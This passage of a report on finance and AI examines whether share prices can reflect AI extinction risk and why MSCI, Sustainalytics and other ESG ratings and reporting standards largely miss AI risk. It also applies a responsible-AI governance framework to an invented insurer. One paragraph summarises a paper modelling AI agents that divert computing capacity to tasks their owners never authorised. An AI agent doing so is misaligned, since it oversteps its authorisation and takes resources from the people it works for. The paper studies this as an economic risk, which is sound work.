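An analyst also cannot work backwards from prices to the risk. In Chen's full results, a 0.8% yearly chance of a singularity, with 5% of singularities ending in extinction, gives ratios of 20.2 for AI shares and 12.1 for others. A 1% yearly chance, with 20% ending in extinction, gives 20.5 and 12.0. The two markets would look much the same to an investor, but the yearly chance of extinction is 0.04% in the first and 0.2% in the second, or about 1% and 6% over 30 years. Bond yields don't settle the question,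 because the prospect of a boom and the prospect of extinction both raise them.

Even if investors knew the odds exactly, share prices would leave out the largest part of the harm. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can raise its value by 5% by skipping some safety tests, but doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. The shares should then be worth 1.05 × 0.999, or about $1.049 trillion, so the owners gain $49 billion. At the $10 million per life used in Jones's estimate, the added risk to the US population of about 340 million costs roughly $3.4 trillion. The share price is correct to rise, even though the cost falls on people who own none of the shares. Shareholders face the danger too, but selling their shares would not protect them from it, so it does not affect what they will pay.

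Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar gap for disasters that people survive. The paper, by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks their owners never authorised. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every company becomes. Investors allow for their own exposure to that loss but treat its probability as fixed, even though their investment affects it, so the market can build too much AI capacity. In a version with two industries, however, the market builds too little in one of them. To put rough numbers on the model, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates imply little diversion and little added risk for now.

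### Under-priced, or outside what a price can express

Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, argues that markets severely under-price the risk of extinction. On this account, markets price dangers with a track record well but struggle with those that have never materialised, especially when they are by-products of something profitable. Growiec compares this to the mortgage boom before 2007, when investors overlooked a growing risk until it brought down banks.

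Part of this is a claim of ordinary mispricing, which could be true. If 20% of singularities would cause extinction but investors assumed that none would, they would pay 26.5 times dividends for AI shares worth 20.5 times, about 29% too much. If they overlooked a plain 1% yearly chance of extinction, they would pay about 11% too much for all shares. The problem Chow and colleagues raise for bonds also applies here, because an investor who spots the error may have no way to profit from it. Traders who bet against mortgage bonds before 2008 made money when the crisis came, but nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so the usual pressure to correct prices is weak.

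The rest of Growiec's complaint concerns the deaths, which no share price could reflect. Even a perfectly informed market would value the reckless developer at $1.049 trillion, so it is misleading to call the deaths under-priced, as if better-informed investors would solve the problem. Laws or liability that affect the company before a disaster could change that valuation.

The claim that markets under-price risk makes most sense for serious AI disasters that most people would survive, such as a long failure of payment systems. Companies would lose money, options and insurance could pay out, and survivors would badly want the cash. If markets misprice that risk, investors can lose money and the error can become apparent.

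### Other explanations of high valuations

Hedging is only one possible reason for high AI valuations. The simplest alternative is that investors hope for large returns, which the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* mentions along with the advantages of moving first. Another is a bubble, which Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, expects to burst soon. Cheaper borrowing is a weak explanation because long-term real interest rates have risen since 2023.

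Returns in years without a singularity offer one way to tell these apart. Insurance loses money in such years, and in Chen's main example AI shares return 5.8%, against 9.7% for other shares. The record so far is quite different, as *Hedging the Singularity* notes that the Nasdaq has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Growing fear of a singularity could reconcile this with the theory, because a rise in p from 0.1% to 1% would lift the ratio for AI shares from 10.4 to 26.5, and for other shares only from 9.8 to 13.3. But then the gain should come from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. Hedging is not needed to explain any part of the gain that comes from higher profits, and according to the paper, some of it does.

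It would help more to know who buys the shares. If people buy AI shares as a hedge, those whose wages AI threatens should hold more of them than similar people in safer jobs. If they buy out of hope, optimism should predict holdings better than occupation does. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) is a possible starting point because it links occupations to how closely share prices move with AI. Companies that employ many installers, maintenance workers and instructors tend to gain when AI shares do, and those that employ many scientists and healthcare staff tend to lose. But a company's shares can also rise because it is replacing its workers, so these results would need to be combined with wage data.

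Public policy would provide a sharper test. If a government credibly promised to tax private AI owners 10% after a singularity and give the money to households, Chen's AI ratio would fall from 26.5 to about 14.8 under the paper's assumptions about waste. The tax takes nothing from dividends on listed shares, and neither hope nor a bubble would explain a fall of that size. A real proposal would probably also tax AI companies' profits, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

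Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was a small natural experiment on whether ordinary investors had been buying Nvidia or Microsoft as a substitute for a developer they could not own. If they had, some of the premium on those shares should have disappeared. But the listing came in the middle of the autumn sell-off, so a fall in their prices relative to profits could equally have come from a deflating bubble.

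## Finding AI in today's ESG ratings and reporting standards

Many factors besides AI risk affect share and bond prices, so ESG ratings may show that risk more clearly. Rating firms publish much of their method, so anyone can check which risks count towards a grade and by how much. MSCI's model does not score AI as a separate topic, but several of the topics it scores relate to AI.

### How MSCI builds a rating

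MSCI bases the grade on 33 key issues, such as carbon emissions and labour management, which it scores and weights. Under its *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), six governance issues, including boards, pay and tax, apply to every company. The other 27 are environmental or social, and MSCI usually scores a company on two to seven of them, depending on its industry.

To choose those, MSCI estimates how much harm each line of business does. For health and safety it uses accident statistics, which show 0.45 deaths a year per 1,000 employees in underground coal mines and 0.13 in surface mines. It converts such figures to a scale from 0 to 10, averages them over the companies in each of 163 sub-industries, and ranks the results. MSCI typically assigns an issue to a sub-industry that ranks in the top fifth and averages at least 5. So although the rating aims to measure financial risk, MSCI chooses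 which risks it covers largely on the basis of externalities.

The weights depend on how much the sub-industry contributes to the harm and how soon the issue is likely to affect companies. A high-impact issue expected within two years counts three times as much as a low-impact issue more than five years away. Each environmental or social issue usually makes up 5% to 30% of the total, and governance makes up at least 33%.

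For each environmental or social risk, MSCI compares the company's exposure with the quality of its management, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

key issue score = 7 − (max(exposure, 2) − management)

Under MSCI's method, a company with an exposure score of 5 and a management score of 5 scores 7. If its exposure score were 9, it would need a management score of 9 to get the same result. Exposure depends mostly on what the company does and where, and management on its policies, programmes and track record. MSCI subtracts points from the management score for controversies, which it grades by how serious and widespread the alleged harm is.

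The last step compares the company with its industry. MSCI takes the weighted average of all the scores and rescales it:

adjusted score = 10 × (average − industry minimum) / (industry maximum − industry minimum)

The minimum normally lies within the bottom 5% of the industry's scores and the maximum within the top 5%. The adjusted score falls into one of seven equal bands, each about 1.43 points wide, which correspond to letters from CCC to AAA.

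### A software company's score

In a presentation of its new model, MSCI (2026) calculated the privacy score of an unnamed US consumer electronics company as an example. The company scored 10 on eight of ten indicators and 5 on the other two, which were its measures against data breaches (weighted 11.7%) and its data protection programmes for suppliers (7.5%). Its score before controversies was therefore 10 − 5 × (0.117 + 0.075), or 9.0. A controversy lowered this by 1.3 points, to a management score of 7.7. With an exposure of 8.5, its key issue score for privacy was 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2.

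Suppose a software company has the same privacy scores. The other numbers below are invented, including the weights. (MSCI shows the average weights for each industry in its *ESG Industry Materiality Map*.)

| Issue | Weight | Exposure | Management | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 30% | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 1.86 |
| Human capital development | 25% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.38 |
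| Carbon emissions | 5% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| Governance | 40% | | | 6.0 | 2.40 |
| Weighted average | | | | | 6.09 |

If the industry minimum is 3.0 and the maximum is 7.5, the adjusted score is 10 × 3.09/4.5, or about 6.9. That is an A, the third-highest letter rating.

Suppose that the company trained an AI model on its customers' private messages and a regulator found out. Under MSCI's 2024 scale, a "severe" controversy deducted 2.5 points if it pointed to structural problems and 1.3 if it did not. The 2.5-point deduction would lower the privacy score to 5.0 and the adjusted score to 6.1, which is still an A. A "very severe" controversy, the worst kind, deducted 5 points, which would lower the privacy score to 2.5 and the adjusted score to 4.4, a BBB. The company would thus drop one rating level, unless MSCI's committees also raised the weight on privacy, as they can for a company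 facing controversies.

### AI in version 5.0

MSCI moved its ESG ratings to version 5.0 of its model on 23 March 2026. It expected about 37% of companies to change letter rating, roughly 26 percentage points of that because of the new model and 11 because of new data. None of the changes listed in MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) mentions AI, and the list of 33 key issues that MSCI (2026) published the same month has no AI issue. MSCI's presentation describes AI as a way to process company data faster.

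The rating can still reflect AI through other issues, most obviously privacy. But the ten privacy indicators in MSCI's illustration cover matters such as staff training, audits and security certificates, and none concerns AI. An earlier description of the privacy issue (MSCI, 2024) included an indicator for whether a company commits to holding as little personal data as possible and to not collecting it from third parties. That commitment is directly relevant to AI models trained on material from the internet, but the indicator is not among the ten, whose weights add up to 100%.

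The measure of exposure has a similar gap. In the 2024 formula, a company's exposure to privacy risk depended on the sensitivity of data in its line of business, the frequency and cost of breaches there, whether it collected personal data, and which countries it sold in. A company that began training AI models on data it already held would not have raised its exposure.

Labour management is a weaker route for AI to affect a rating. MSCI treats it as a medium-term issue where it concerns workers' productivity and a short-term one where strikes are common, and both concern the company's own operations. The issue therefore doesn't cover jobs that a company's software eliminates at its customers, or the job applicants who say Workday's screening tools disadvantaged them, since they never worked for Workday. The applicants' complaint would most likely affect Workday's rating as a controversy.

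MSCI can also add an issue for a single company, for example after a severe controversy or because the company's business is unusual. About 21% of companies had such an addition in March 2024. But the additions MSCI describes come from its existing list of issues, so a developer of frontier models might be given "Product Safety & Quality" but not an issue about losing control of a model.

AI companies, like all others, lose governance points for weaknesses in areas such as pay and business ethics. A company whose board ignored AI risk could lose points if a scandal followed.

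Version 5.0 improves the measurement of AI's resource use more than that of any other AI harm. It introduces a standard method for scoring actual performance on ten issues, including carbon emissions, water stress and product safety. The method uses each company's intensity, which usually means use per unit of sales, and its trend. A data-centre operator that doubled both its sales and its water use would show no change in intensity, even though it would be taking twice as much water from the local supply.

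MSCI's new treatment of controversies could make AI harms harder to detect. Besides the severity of a case, MSCI now considers the company's role in it and whether it is over. MSCI (2025) described the plan as reducing the impact of "indirect and concluded controversies". That is sensible for many cases, but AI harms often involve a chain of companies. If a bank's lending tool discriminates and the tool runs on another company's model, the model's developer may well count as indirectly involved.

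MSCI's list once included an issue about systemic danger, "Financial System Instability". It belonged to a theme on government and public policy until 2015, when MSCI moved it to corporate behaviour. MSCI removed it on 9 November 2020, in an update that also dropped separate issues for anti-competitive practices and for corruption and instability, and rebuilt the governance score. The model history gives no reason, so the removal is poor evidence that MSCI thought systemic risk unimportant. Anyone proposing an issue for a technological singularity therefore has precedents for both rating systemic danger and dropping it.

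### Why the method misses AI

MSCI could give AI its own key issue without changing its formulas, but the formulas would still give little weight to frontier AI risk. One reason is that MSCI chooses issues using average exposure across a sub-industry. Suppose a sub-industry contains 400 software companies, of which five build frontier models and have an exposure score of 10, while the rest score 1. The average is 1.1, far below the threshold of 5 for adding an issue, because the danger comes from only a handful of companies. MSCI also relies on industry statistics such as accident rates, which do not exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

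If MSCI added an AI issue for software, the issue's weight would depend heavily on timing. At 5%, the lowest usual weight, a company that improved its score on the issue from 0 to 10 would raise its weighted average by 0.5. With the industry range used above, its adjusted score would rise by 1.1, less than one letter grade. At 15%, the same improvement would raise the adjusted score by 3.3, more than two letter grades.

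Raters classify an issue's timing partly by judgment. Under MSCI's framework, an issue is short-term if regulation is pending or imminent in key markets, and long-term if mainly specialists scrutinize it. Discrimination by AI systems is already the subject of laws and lawsuits, so a rater could reasonably call it short-term. An analyst who expected trouble from frontier AI within two to five years would call that risk medium-term, and one who did not would call it long-term.

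Industry adjustment is a more basic obstacle, because it removes from the rating any risk that a whole industry shares. If a new AI danger lowered every software company's score by one point, the company in the example would fall from 6.09 to 5.09, and its adjusted score from 6.9 to 4.6, a BBB. But MSCI reviews the industry minimum and maximum at least once a year, and sooner if the industry average moves by 0.2 or more. Once the minimum and maximum had also fallen by a point, to 2.0 and 6.5, the company would be back at 6.9 and an A, even though the danger had not changed.

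MSCI intends this. Under its 2024 method, it sets the minimum and maximum partly to avoid rating changes that mostly go in one direction. If the modelled ratio of upgrades to downgrades falls outside 0.7 to 1.3, MSCI can draw the boundaries more loosely. The resulting letter suits an investor who has to hold some software companies and wants the best of them, but it doesn't help one deciding whether to own the industry at all. The backlash that Anthropic warned could follow an accident at any frontier developer would be an industry-wide risk that the letter doesn't help that second investor judge.

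A company's letter rating also depends on its peer group. Under its 2024 method, MSCI puts makers of operating systems and other software in the same group as IT consultants and owners of data-centre buildings. Companies whose main business is online media, such as Alphabet and Meta, are in a different group. MSCI can therefore rate two developers of similar AI models against different competitors.

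The method also rewards paperwork. All ten privacy indicators in MSCI's illustration describe policies, procedures and safeguards, so a company with complete documents can score 10 until someone accuses it of misusing data. On the pay issue, a company loses about 0.2 points if executives' pay has no link to sustainability metrics. MSCI relies entirely on the company's own reporting for this and "does not consider the effectiveness of those metrics", so a bonus for publishing a set of AI principles would presumably count.

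MSCI tries not to penalise companies too heavily for failing to disclose data. Under the 2024 method, a company that disclosed no injury data received 3 out of 10 for safety performance, a higher score than the worst performers that did report. The new performance scores should make ratings depend more on results, but they do not cover privacy or labour management, the two social issues most closely related to AI.

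Scores based on paperwork can still contain useful information. Ceccarelli and Wang found that MSCI's privacy scores predicted which shares did better around ChatGPT's release. A company that trains its staff and audits its systems may be more careful in ways that no indicator measures.

### How other rating firms differ

Sustainalytics, owned by the investment research firm Morningstar, measures a company's unmanaged risk. Its score starts at zero and rises with the risk, and investors can compare scores across industries. A danger shared by every software company could therefore raise the whole industry's scores and keep them high, which makes the design better suited to AI than MSCI's in this respect.

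Sustainalytics' ratings do not necessarily count AI risk. According to its *Methodology Abstract ESG Risk Ratings* (2024), the firm chooses material issues for each sub-industry and reviews them every year. The main changes of June 2024, described in its *ESG Risk Rating*, added an issue on water and expanded the one on data privacy to cover more of cybersecurity, but did not add an AI issue. Sustainalytics' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* describes that issue as focused on the safe handling of personally identifiable information, which would cover a model that leaks medical records but not one that helps someone make a weapon.

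ISS STOXX, whose corporate rating runs from A+ to D−, sits between the two. It sets a "Prime" threshold for each industry, which equals 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately ranks companies against their peers. ISS also collects data on directors' experience. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) uses these data to report that about two thirds of S&P 500 boards include a non-executive director with AI skills, and 24% include three or more such directors. These figures could be used in a governance score, but like a privacy policy, they describe a company's capacity to manage a risk and not how well it does so.

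S&P Global scores companies from 0 to 100 using an annual questionnaire that varies by industry. Companies can choose to answer it, and S&P Global uses public information for those that don't. The questionnaire changes every year, so S&P Global could add a question about AI quickly. The answers would rely on companies' own accounts, as the filings do.

These differences in design are one reason raters disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global, and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, with pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.54, one rater's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from the big agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

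The study also attributed 56% of the disagreement to differences in how raters measure the same topic, 38% to differences in which topics they include, and only 6% to differences in weights. So even if every rater added an AI issue, they would probably disagree about which companies handled AI well. One might count published policies while another counted incidents. When two raters both give an AI company a high grade, an analyst should check whether AI affected either grade.

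Agreement between raters might not be independent evidence. Four academics argued in a working paper that an MSCI committee overrides changes produced by its model, possibly to stay in line with competitors and to spare investors the cost of trading. MSCI (2026) rejected this, arguing that the researchers had reconstructed its scores inaccurately and misunderstood its process. MSCI's published method does let committees modify a company's adjusted score in predefined situations, so the dispute is over how often they do it and why.

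### How AI companies came to fill ESG funds

The features that hide AI risk in a rating also help large AI companies get into sustainable funds. Many of these funds follow an index that picks the best-rated companies in each sector to stay close to the market. Technology companies must therefore make up a large part of the index, as they do of the market. At the end of 2025, the seven largest US technology companies accounted for about a third of the S&P 500.

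Selecting the top-rated companies in each sector can increase an AI company's weight in an index. Several MSCI indexes are designed to include half of each sector by market value. A company that makes up 8% of the market and qualifies therefore makes up about 16% of the index. Nvidia was a little under 8% of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025. A company that fails to qualify has its weight drop to zero, so a small change in a rating can move a great deal of money.

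Relative ratings can produce odd results in other industries too. In 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices dropped Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG index but kept ExxonMobil. Tesla's score had hardly changed, but other carmakers' scores had improved, while the index ranked ExxonMobil against other energy companies.

AI companies also tended to look clean on environmental measures. Software causes few direct emissions, and Nvidia outsources its chip manufacturing. MSCI scores chip designers separately from chip manufacturers, which use far more water. Data centre growth weakens this advantage for cloud companies.

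The European Union's exclusion rules for ESG funds do not specifically cover AI. Its guidelines on fund names, which have applied to existing funds since May 2025, require most funds with terms such as "ESG" in their names to exclude companies involved in tobacco, controversial weapons and, above certain revenue limits, fossil fuels. The rule most likely to exclude an AI company is the one against companies that violate the UN Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption.

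An investor who buys a sustainable fund to avoid AI risk may therefore take on more of it than they would with an ordinary index fund.

### What the ISSB asks companies to report

Raters depend on company disclosures, so reporting rules limit what a rating can measure. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which belongs to the same foundation as the International Accounting Standards Board, issued its general standard, IFRS S1, in June 2023. The standard requires a company to disclose the sustainability risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The company must also explain how it governs and manages them, and which metrics and targets it uses.

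In principle, IFRS S1 covers AI without naming it. It also requires companies to consider unlikely outcomes with a high impact, which fits frontier AI risk well. But companies only have to report financially material risks, so a company can leave out damage that will never cost it money. ISSB standards such as IFRS S1 also bind companies only where governments adopt them, and the United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, has not adopted them.

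For details, companies must consider the SASB standards, a set of 77 industry standards that the ISSB took over in 2022. The software and IT services standard covers data privacy, data security, energy and water use, recruitment, competition, and "managing systemic risks from technology disruptions". The metrics for this last topic, which sounds close to AI risk, count service failures and customer downtime. They would miss the harm from a model that worked without interruption and gave thousands of people the same harmful advice.

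The ISSB is revising these standards, but software was not on its priority list. In July 2025 it proposed full revisions for nine industries, eight in mining, fossil fuels and materials, plus processed foods. Its next priorities were electric utilities, agricultural products, and meat, poultry and dairy. This order makes sense for a board concerned with climate and nature, and the work on utilities may improve information about who supplies power to data centres.

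In 2024, the ISSB also began a human capital research project on how companies' management of their workers affects their prospects. New requirements could make it easier to see where AI is replacing staff or changing their work. Geng found in 2023 that no company could give a useful number for the jobs it might cut, which shows why a common metric would help. In late 2025, however, the board moved ahead with disclosures on nature while human capital remained at the research stage.

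### The EU's reporting and rating rules

The EU's reporting rules require more, because they test for impact materiality as well as financial materiality. The detailed standards cover ten topics, from climate change to business conduct, and none is about AI. Several cover related issues, including one on the company's own workforce and one on consumers, which deals with privacy and discrimination. A company that finds a significant impact outside the standards must add its own disclosure, so an AI developer could not leave out a serious danger to the public just because no standard covers it.

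In early 2026 the EU limited this reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly turnover, so it will cover fewer companies than first planned. Large groups from outside the EU are due to report from the 2028 financial year if their turnover there is more than €450 million. That would include the biggest US technology companies, but their first reports would not come out until 2029.

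A separate regulation has applied to the rating firms themselves since 2 July 2026 (Sunhat, *MSCI ESG Ratings 2026*, 2026). It puts them under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority and requires them to disclose more about their methods. A firm that combines environmental, social and governance factors in a single grade must disclose the weight of each. The regulation leaves the choice of method to the firm, so it does not require anyone to rate AI risk, but the disclosures make it easier to find out when a firm leaves that risk out. MSCI's *Policy to Review, Revise S&C Methodologies and Models* (2026) sets out how the firm will revise its methods in line with the regulation.

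Some firms may start to rate impact as well. Clarity AI's *Double Materiality ESG Rating* (2026) consults on a rating for about 16,000 companies in 169 industries that would measure both how sustainability issues affect a company and how the company affects people and the planet. This would be a general ESG rating, not a rating of AI. It could in principle count the 10,000 of damage to outsiders in the first section's example, but to do so before the failure happened, Clarity AI would have to estimate how likely the failure was and what it would cost.

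## Assessing a company's AI governance, data use and labour practices

The main ESG ratings do not score AI as a separate topic, so an analyst who wants to know how well a company handles it has to ask the company. *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), by the Australian fund manager Alphinity and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, provides a procedure for this. Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed 28 listed companies, 60% of them Australian, and studied 25 others from public documents. About a third of the companies they invited declined, some because they had done little with AI and others because they worried about market-sensitive information, so the companies that agreed were probably better prepared than most.

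The analyst works out which of a company's AI uses matter, then scores its governance on ten indicators. If the results look worrying, the analyst goes on to as many as 42 detailed questions. The procedure suits ordinary companies that use AI in their business. (Developers of the most capable models pose other dangers and need other questions.)

An invented home insurer, Marlow, will show how it works. Marlow employs 6,000 people, and its shares are worth $2 billion.

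### Which AI uses matter

The analyst lists the company's AI uses from its annual report and investor presentations, then checks the list with its investor relations staff. The analyst can start from Alphinity and CSIRO's list of 27 common uses in nine sectors, such as fraud detection in finance and in-store surveillance in retail. The company may not have a complete list itself. In a Morgan Stanley survey of 200 executives who work on AI governance, only 41% said their company had a full inventory of its AI models with someone responsible for each.

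Each use of AI gets three ratings. Regulatory risk follows the categories of the EU's AI Act, so a tool that scans résumés is high risk and a spam filter is low risk. Impact is high if the use affects eight or nine of nine environmental and social topics, medium if it affects four to seven, and low if it affects three or fewer. Scope is "systemic" if a failure could threaten the wider economy and "industry" if not.

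*Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) gives the arithmetic behind the framework. The analyst adds the three scores, and a total of 2 or more is high, at least 1 but less than 2 is medium, and less than 1 is low. For Marlow, this report uses invented point values of 0 for a low rating, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one, and adds 1 for systemic scope. These values reproduce the medium ratings that Alphinity and CSIRO gave both important AI uses in their own example, a consumer company.

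| Marlow's AI use | Regulatory risk | Topics affected | Scope | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | high (1) | 4 (0.5) | industry (0) | 1.5 | medium |
| Scoring call-centre staff | high (1) | 5 (0.5) | industry (0) | 1.5 | medium |
| Pricing home insurance | medium (0.5) | 5 (0.5) | industry (0) | 1.0 | medium |
| Filtering spam | low (0) | 1 (0) | industry (0) | 0 | low |

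The analyst can now ignore the spam filter. The other three uses, including the hiring tool, all come out as medium, although job applicants are already suing over such tools. This is partly because the impact rating counts topics without weighing them and treats benefits the same as harms. A use that slightly improves eight topics gets a high impact rating, while one that does serious damage in three gets a low rating. The framework lets analysts overrule the result, and the analyst should raise the hiring tool to high.

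### Ten governance indicators

Next, the analyst gives Marlow a point for each indicator it meets.

| Indicator | Marlow's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | The risk committee oversees AI and gets a yearly report | 1 |
| Board capability | One director used to run technology at a bank | 1 |
| Public AI policy | On the company's website | 1 |
| Rules for sensitive uses | None | 0 |
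| Target, such as the share of staff trained | None | 0 |
| Person or team responsible | The chief risk officer | 1 |
| Staff awareness programme | A yearly online course | 1 |
| Policy built into other processes | "Applies across the business" | 1 |
| Internal tracking of AI incidents | The company keeps a register | 1 |
| Published metrics | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 8 to 10 is strong, 4 to 7 moderate and 3 or less weak, so Marlow falls just short of strong. But the indicators all carry the same weight, so a company that neither tracked its AI incidents nor built its policy into its purchasing and product development could still score 8.

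The analyst should therefore ask for evidence behind each answer. Suppose Marlow's personnel department bought the hiring tool without applying the AI policy, and the incident register is empty even though several applicants have complained. Marlow would lose two points and drop to 5, which is still rated moderate. The list of failed indicators is more useful than the total. In Alphinity and CSIRO's example, the consumer company also scored 5, and the assessment ended with four requests to its management, including requests to publish its AI policy and assess the social impact of its AI.

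Of the companies Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI but only 10% had published one. The lack of a published policy is therefore poor evidence that a company has none, but it is a reason to ask.

### What boards disclose

Marlow's answers about its board would put it ahead of most US companies. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, examined 3,048 of them in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), using data from January 2026. It found that 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI, 9% acknowledged having an AI policy, and 16% had at least one director with AI skills.

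Larger companies disclose more. Glass Lewis, which advises on shareholder votes, found that 54% of the S&P 100 disclosed some form of board oversight of AI (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). Its study, *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026), also found that fewer than a third disclosed both oversight and a formal policy. JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies explicitly naming AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025.

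The newest figures are in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026), also from Glass Lewis. About 21% of Russell 1000 companies that held annual meetings by June 2026 had an AI policy, up from 15% a year earlier. In Europe, about seven in ten large companies disclosed board oversight of AI. More than half of large companies in continental Europe had an AI policy, up from about one in five in 2025.

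Counts of directors with AI skills vary widely with who counts them. Henderson and Smith (2026), of the accounting firm EY, report in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* that 37% of S&P 500 companies cite AI experience for at least one director. Morgan Stanley's figure for the same index and year, given in the last section, is two thirds. EY counts the experience that companies cite in their proxy statements, the documents they send shareholders before a vote. ISS, which supplied Morgan Stanley's data, tags any director whose background includes AI, machine learning or a related topic. By EY's count, 5% of S&P 500 directors have AI experience, and by ISS's count, 17% of non-executive directors do.

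An analyst comparing two companies must therefore take both figures from the same source. Even then, tagging directors as having AI skills is weak evidence of good AI governance. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards by 2022, almost the same share as among all directors, so many companies probably did not recruit them for their knowledge of AI.

### What large investors ask for

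Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held shares in nearly 9,000 companies in 2024. *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) summarises the fund's demands as board accountability, explainability and transparency, and robust risk management. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, the fund's chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, wrote that AI could bring "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and to the people their activities affect. A year later, Smith Ihenacho said that boards still had much to learn about AI (*Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says*, Cyprus Mail, 2024).

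Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, built a tool for assessing individual companies. It worked with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability on *Achieving Effective AI Governance*, a report it presents as a practical guide for investors. According to the magazine *portfolio institutional*, the tool covers governance, strategy, risk management and performance reporting. Railpen suggests that investors first screen their whole portfolio for AI risk and then talk to the companies that matter most. IPE reported that Railpen has also added responsible technology to its 2026 voting policy.

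The French fund manager Amundi goes into the most detail about people. In *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment* (2026), it asks companies to know which AI systems they use, govern them, account for their effects and adapt as the technology changes. Amundi argues that investors face more social risk from ordinary companies that use AI than from its developers, although developers get most of the attention. It wants the people who oversee AI to have the power to delay or withdraw a system, and workers and customers to have a usable way to challenge a decision.

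All three investors want boards to take responsibility. Norges Bank Investment Management concentrates on whether a company can explain and control its systems, Railpen has a separate heading for performance reporting, and Amundi adds specific demands about workers and redress. None of the ten indicators covers complaints from outside the company, so Marlow could score 10 out of 10 without giving a rejected job applicant any way to contest the decision.

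Companies fall well short of these expectations. ISS-Corporate reports that 58% of investors in an ISS survey thought companies that use AI heavily should already apply a global framework for evaluating its risks. Amundi cites research by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO in which nearly 90% of companies had not publicly committed to any named framework. Only 13% disclosed a policy to ensure human oversight of the technology, and 2.3% had a dedicated channel for complaints about AI.

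### The detailed questions

Marlow's hiring tool and its scoring of staff justify moving on to the 42 questions. Alphinity and CSIRO group these under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and the analyst can select those relevant to a law, ESG topic or type of company. For high-risk AI, Lee and colleagues mark 17 questions as mandatory and five as optional.

Each answer scores from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (comprehensive disclosure). The average score under each principle is rated unacceptable below 1.5, weak from 1.5 to 3, moderate from 3 to 4.5, and strong at 4.5 or more. The next table gives Marlow's results on ten questions under four principles.

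| Principle | Marlow's scores | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | diverse AI team 4, checks for bias 1, accessibility 3 | 2.7 | weak |
| Privacy and security | defence against attacks 5, documented data sources 2 | 3.5 | moderate |
| Contestability | complaints from staff 4, complaints from outsiders 0 | 2.0 | weak |
| Accountability | risk measures 3, reporting incidents to outsiders 1, clear roles 5 | 3.0 | moderate |

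Averaging hides some bad answers. Marlow scores moderate on accountability, although it tells outsiders almost nothing about incidents, because its clear job descriptions raise its average.

A more serious problem is that the points reward disclosure. If Marlow published a thorough audit showing that its hiring tool unfairly rejects older people, it would earn a 5 for its checks on bias. The analyst should record how complete each answer is separately from what it shows about the company's conduct.

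### Consent, copyright and privacy

In Morgan Stanley's survey, 90% of executives said data risks, including privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination, were a material risk from their company's use of AI, and 56% said they were the biggest. Companies told Alphinity and CSIRO the same thing, but none raised human rights or modern slavery as a concern. The share-price studies described earlier give investors a particular reason to care about privacy.

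Consent depends on what people thought they were agreeing to. Marlow tells callers it records calls "for training purposes", which most would take to mean training staff. If Marlow also trains an AI model on the recordings, the analyst should ask when it told customers this and whether they could refuse.

The framework's only question on copyright is whether the company documents its data sources. The largest claims so far have been against developers. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that only buys AI should be able to show an analyst the contract clause that sets out who pays if the supplier's model copies someone's work.

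The number of data breaches a company has reported to regulators, per million customers, is easier to compare between companies than their privacy policies and security certificates, because the law sets the threshold for reporting. EU law, for example, requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Discrimination and the Workday case

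Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone examines thousands of decisions together. Marlow's pricing model excludes race but uses postcodes, which can stand in for race or income. Amundi warns that many companies check individual decisions more readily than patterns across all their customers.

The lawsuit against Workday, described in the first section, shows how this can become a legal risk. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. The court's May 2025 decision was preliminary and did not settle whether the software discriminated against older applicants, which Workday denies. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective action to people screened with HiredScore, a recruiting product that Workday had bought. Employers that use Workday's tools can still be liable even if Workday is too, so an analyst should ask them for their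 own results.

The most useful result is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool passes one group divided by the rate for another. Suppose Marlow's tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 21% of those over 40, for a ratio of 0.70. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

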